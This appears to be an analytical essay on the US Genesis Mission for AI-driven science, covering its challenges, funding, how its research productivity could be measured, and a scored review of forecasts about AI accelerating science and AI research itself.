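Nobody could design, build and run a plant within the award's three years, so the department will have to judge the work on smaller steps. It could give two similar teams the same part of a licence application, let only one use the new AI tools, and have reviewers compare the time taken and the errors. Faster licences alone wouldn't show that the AI had worked, because in May 2025 Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Comparing the teams would help separate the effect of AI from that of the rule changes.

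### Physics without a finish line

The "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" challenge has no numerical target. The department wants an AI that learns from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys together. It should then speed up analysis "by orders of magnitude", spot anomalies that point to new physics, and propose theories that fit all the data.

Physicists can easily test whether the AI speeds up their work by analysing the same data with and without it. Its ability to find anomalies is harder to test, but the department could hide fake signals in collider data and count how many the AI finds and how often it raises a false alarm. LIGO ran a similar test in 2010, when a few members of the collaboration secretly added a fake gravitational-wave signal to the detectors' data to see whether their colleagues would find it.

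A theory that fits all existing data would be weak evidence of success, since physicists already have many of those. A theory that predicted a surprising measurement before anyone had made it would be much stronger evidence. But if the available data contain no trace of new physics, even a perfect AI would find none. The search could therefore fail even if the AI worked well, which is a good reason for the department to set separate targets for the two.

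Gil looks for problems that have "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it gets larger and learns from more data. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory told him that their model of particle and nuclear physics, which drew on 300 petabytes of collider data, improves in this way. That is a reason to give the model more computing power, but it doesn't show that the model will lead to discoveries. A model can get better at predicting ordinary collisions without revealing anything unusual.

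### Platform or challenges?

IFP supports Genesis but thinks it is trying to do too much, and contrasts its 26 challenges with the Manhattan Project's single goal. It wants the department to choose either the challenges or the platform as its top priority. An AI for nuclear cleanup needs the records and experts of a few particular sites, while a platform for all of science needs common standards across every laboratory. If the department chooses the challenges, IFP advises it to pick a handful and set measurable outcomes for each, citing the nuclear target as a good example.

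The department has since expanded the list from 26 challenges to 33. IFP itself says narrowing it is hard because each laboratory specialises in different challenges, and members of Congress may oppose a programme that leaves out their own state.

There is a reasonable case for breadth, at least for the platform. The Protein Data Bank made AlphaFold possible, though it was never a mission with one goal. A shared store of data and computing could be similarly useful even if most of the 33 challenges fail. IFP's criticism is much stronger for the challenges themselves. The 278 projects selected in July shared roughly $300 million, a fifth of which went to the nuclear award. The others averaged less than $1 million each, which can pay for a promising test but not for solving a national problem.

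Genesis is also a less direct test of whether directed research missions work than its comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The programme as a whole has a deadline but no agreed measure by which outsiders could judge its success. For now, it is mostly a way of funding research with shared tools, though some of its challenges could become missions if the department gave them a defined goal, a deadline and enough money.

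### Is other research losing money?

As Lockwood understands it, the department took the $293 million from the research budgets of its existing programmes and made researchers compete to win it back. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The sum looks small beside the roughly $8 billion a year that the department's Office of Science receives. But Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* reports that running laboratories and facilities takes up more of that budget than research grants do. Grants would then total less than $4 billion, and $293 million would be more than 7 per cent of them. The real share is probably lower, because other parts of the department also contributed. (Granted AI is also a commercial site, so its figures deserve some caution.)

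Both sides could be partly right. If a nuclear physicist loses an ordinary grant but wins a Genesis award, the money stays in physics, but the physicist now has to use AI. A colleague whose work doesn't suit AI loses the ordinary grant and has no Genesis award to replace it. The department could settle much of the dispute by publishing the number and value of new grants in each field, counted with and without Genesis awards, for the years before and after 2025.

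Researchers have better grounds to worry about the White House's plans for 2027. The White House proposed cutting funding for modelling Earth and environmental systems by 76 per cent and directing the rest towards AI and Genesis, AIP reports. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes a proposal to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomes Genesis but warns that it can't replace the NSF, which paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. Congress sets the budget, so these cuts were only proposals. If Congress accepted cuts on this scale, Genesis would have to make the remaining research far more productive just to keep total output steady.

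### What the first year produced

Earlier in 2026, Gil promised "quite a lot of results this year", FedScoop reported. In November he told Wilkinson that the mission was making good progress but was "limited by funding". He called it a decade-long effort that needs Congress to adopt it as its own. The mission's consortium had about 70 organisations by then, up from about 40 in July.

Most of the scientific results reported so far are tools or work in progress. Savannah River National Laboratory is using AI to study the gases that escape when workers turn nuclear waste into glass, and this research could reduce stoppages. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is combining AI with simulations to design fusion plants. Neither laboratory has announced a finished discovery from this work.

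This is disappointing only by the standard of Gil's promise. Teams selected in July could hardly have finished a nine-month project by November, and most decisions on which Phase I teams may continue are due in 2027. Those decisions will provide the first real evidence of whether the projects work, provided the department publishes the failures as well as the successes. The year's largest AI results in mathematics came from companies, which did not need a national platform or new laboratories.

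### How could anyone measure a doubling?

The mission's original target was to double the productivity and impact of research, but the White House speaks of doubling research output. These aims differ because a country can double its output by spending twice as much, without achieving more with the same money and people.

Counting papers would be the easiest measure but probably the worst. By that measure, the recent increase in arXiv submissions would already count as a near-doubling.

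Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has offered other measures. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI-Powered Genesis Mission for Scientific Research* quotes him telling reporters that new drug approvals have "flatlined or declined" since the 1990s and that the same output now takes more researchers. Drug approvals are a poor measure because they were already rising before Genesis began. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice the yearly average of the 2000s. Most drugs that reach patients by 2035 will also have started development before AI could have influenced much of the work.

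His point about researchers suggests a better method. Economists can choose something people care about, such as the energy a battery stores, and divide its yearly improvement by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers now improve batteries by 4 per cent a year, their productivity would double if they achieved 8 per cent, or if 500 of them achieved 4 per cent. The department would have to choose its measures now, because in 2035 it could pick the ones that had gone well.

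Even a real doubling wouldn't show that Genesis caused it, since scientists everywhere are adopting commercial AI. The 5,000 proposals could be used to estimate the effect of the awards. Reviewers score proposals, and teams just above the cut-off should be very similar to teams just below it, except that they received the money. The economist Sabrina Howell used this method on the energy department's grants to small companies, and found that a first award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. The same comparison for Genesis would cost little, but it wouldn't measure the effect of a platform that everyone can use.

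### Britain, Europe and China

Other governments have made narrower or less measurable promises. Britain published its AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, with up to £137 million in funding. The strategy's first mission resembles Apollo more than Genesis does because it has a clear goal, which is to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030. That goal does not cover the trials themselves.

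The European Union's RAISE programme, which began as a €107 million pilot in the same month, pools computing, data and researchers across countries. It resembles the Genesis platform but has no national challenges. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 puts science first among the areas for AI use. Its main numerical targets, which China could meet without making any more discoveries, are for use of AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

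## The forecasts, their record and their critics

The Genesis Mission has until 2035 to meet its target, but some forecasts about AI and science are already old enough to check. The best known come from Amodei, OpenAI, Holden Karnofsky and Demis Hassabis. Karnofsky was helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he made his forecast. Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs.

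| Who and when | Forecast | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that automates the human work needed to advance science and technology, or something equally transformative | More than 10% likely by 2036, about 50% by 2060 | None |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50–100 years of biological progress, possibly including a 95% fall in cancer deaths | Within 5–10 years | Powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 |
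| Hassabis, April 2025 | An end to disease | "Maybe within the next decade or so" | None stated |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI "research intern", then a true automated AI researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 | None, but OpenAI called these goals and said it might fail |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI makes "very small discoveries", then more significant ones | 2026, then 2028 or later | None |

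### What has come true by December 2026

OpenAI's November forecast underestimated its own models by about two years, at least in mathematics, even though the company had strong reasons to exaggerate. Its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a much larger result than the very small discoveries it had forecast.

OpenAI probably met its goal of an automated research intern too, but it never published a test for one. By mid-August its AI agents were doing about three days of work for every day its research staff worked. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still described the performance of the company's coding agents as uneven. The 2028 goal is harder to meet because a true researcher has to choose good questions as well as carry out the work.

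Nobody can score Karnofsky's forecast before 2036, and even then a single outcome can't show that a 10 per cent chance was wrong. He called the AI he had in mind PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Today's systems come close to it in parts of mathematics but are much further away in laboratory science.

Amodei's forecast period of five to ten years begins when powerful AI exists. The systems of late 2026 meet only part of his definition, so the period may not have started. If it starts in 2027, it will end between 2032 and 2037. His figure for cancer, a 95 per cent fall, at least makes failure easy to recognise. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which adds up to about 18 per cent in a decade. A 95 per cent fall in ten years would require an annual fall of about 26 per cent.

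Hassabis was answering a question on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, and his "maybe" and "or so" make it hard to say when he would be wrong. He has been more precise about Isomorphic. In January 2025 he hoped to have drugs it had designed in clinical trials by the end of that year, and a year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. It is also too early to score a bolder forecast, reported by Wilkins (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, that human-level AI would let people start colonising the galaxy in 2030.

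### Will AI that improves AI overtake the limits?

Many forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development soon, so they think it's a mistake to judge the future of science by today's AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks this view into three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

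If the loop keeps accelerating, it could change things quickly. If AI progress ran at twice its old pace for a year, then four times for a year, then eight times for a year, those three years would bring 14 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Any limit that depends on how capable AI is, such as its weak judgement about which experiments are worth running, could disappear within that time.

Some evidence for the loop comes from METR, the evaluation group, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the details:

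- The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.
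- AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

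### Why Google DeepMind found no speed-up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly. Decrypt wrote in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

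Both findings could be true. The two companies use different models and different tests, and METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past. When METR added other developers' models to the data, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the index may have understated what Anthropic's earlier models could do. Another possibility is that other developers have sped up less, which would fit Google DeepMind's result.

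Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that the acceleration becomes clear once its unreleased internal models are included.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, either. About 88 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader argues from Amdahl's law that if coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the output. Now that code takes less effort to write, people also try ideas they would once have skipped, and those ideas are probably less valuable on average. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work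 had become were only 1.4 to 2 times.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October finding a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. However, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes the models as offering different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. Faisal adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

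AI could also be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be keeping a company's progress steady when it would otherwise slow down.

### How much would reach the laboratory?

Faster AI research brings better AI sooner, but it doesn't directly shorten experiments. Suppose a medical programme needs AI that is two years away at the current pace, followed by ten years of trials and review. Doubling the pace of AI research would cut the total from 12 years to 11, and even having the better AI tomorrow would cut it only to ten.

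A materials programme that needs the same AI, followed by one year of laboratory work, would take two years instead of three. The benefit is therefore largest in the fields that already suit AI best. Better AI could also reduce the number of experiments or pick drugs that fail less often, but we can't work out how much from METR's estimate, which is based on test scores for well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how closely those scores track wider abilities. Epoch AI's researchers found an earlier acceleration that began around 2024, but Epoch similarly warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

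### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

The critics with the best case accept that AI is improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it a transformative technology and take the prospect of self-improvement seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily verified answers, so they could show rapid progress while AI remained bad at deciding what to study.

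Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing this by asking leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is a serious problem for the feedback loop, because the loop has to begin with AI research, which needs no laboratory. The result is less damaging to METR's estimate, since an agent that can't write a good paper alone can still save researchers a lot of time. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models to see whether agents still fall short.

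In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital.

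This argument applies most to missions that aim for large-scale use. It applies little to a mission to prove a theorem or make a superconducting sample, because a small team can do either without waiting for anyone else to change. Institutions can also move fast when they want to, as they did with Covid vaccines.

### Doubts about the dates for medicine

Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who work on computational drug discovery, argued in 2021 that AI work in their field aimed mostly to save time and money, even though reducing failures in clinical trials would be worth far more.

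The number of diseases is another reason to doubt Hassabis's ten-year forecast. There are roughly 7,000 rare diseases, and about 95 per cent of them have no approved treatment. At the FDA's 2024 rate of 50 new drugs a year, it would take more than 130 years to approve one drug for each untreated disease, even if companies worked on nothing else. Approving them all in ten years would take about 665 approvals a year, and the drugs would often treat a disease without curing it.

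The best reply is that one method may treat many diseases. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed in about six months for his particular mutations. If regulators approve the general method instead of testing each version from the beginning, such therapies could reach many people with single-gene diseases. The method would help much less with heart disease or dementia, which usually have many causes.

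Kapoor and colleagues think critics often give up too early, after pointing out that trials are the bottleneck. The next question, in their view, is how to make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation or by reforming regulators. A mission could work on this directly.

### Who gains from the forecasts, and who has been wrong?

Most of the optimists have money at stake. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Hassabis raises money for a company on the prospect of AI-designed drugs, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes him as increasingly focused on that company. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, after making his forecast.

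These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but they don't always lead to the claims one would expect. In September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it free use of their models.

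People who expected slower progress have a poor record on tasks that a computer or an examiner can mark. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experienced forecasters and AI specialists how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The forecasters with the best track records gave it a 2.3 per cent chance, and the AI specialists 8.6 per cent. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Evidence of what AI can't do also goes out of date quickly. Jedlička notes that leading models often scored below 10 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, in early 2025 and later passed 40 per cent.

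The sceptics' forecasts have been more accurate on medicine and fusion, where the optimists' dates have slipped. So a good record in one field is little reason to trust either side's forecasts in another.

### How to write a forecast that can be scored

A forecast needs an event that outsiders can recognise, a source of data, a deadline and a probability. A conditional forecast also needs a way to tell whether its condition has been met. Many sceptical claims fail this test as badly as the optimistic ones. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) states that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI because many key innovations are missing. He gives no date, so if neither company has created it by 2040, both he and his opponents can still say they were right.

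Probabilities let people score a forecast by how confident it was. A common method, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The best forecasters' 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad scores 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6 per cent scores 0.84, while someone who had answered 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One question can make a good forecaster look foolish, so the average over many is a much better guide.

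FutureSearch publishes forecasts in this form and grades them afterwards. It gave Gemini 4 Argon a 10 per cent chance of being released by a certain date, and the model came out five months before that date. If forecasts are well judged, about one release in ten should come before its 10 per cent date, so this case alone isn't evidence of poor judgement, but several like it would be.

Amodei could rewrite his forecast in the same way. He could name a test for powerful AI, say who will run it, and give a probability that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate will be 95 per cent lower ten years after a model passes. He could also add a forecast that people can check sooner. Drugs now spend an average of about ten and a half years in trials and review. If AI is going to compress a century of biology into a decade, that time should fall sharply for drugs that enter trials in the first few years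 after a model passes the test, and he could predict by how much.
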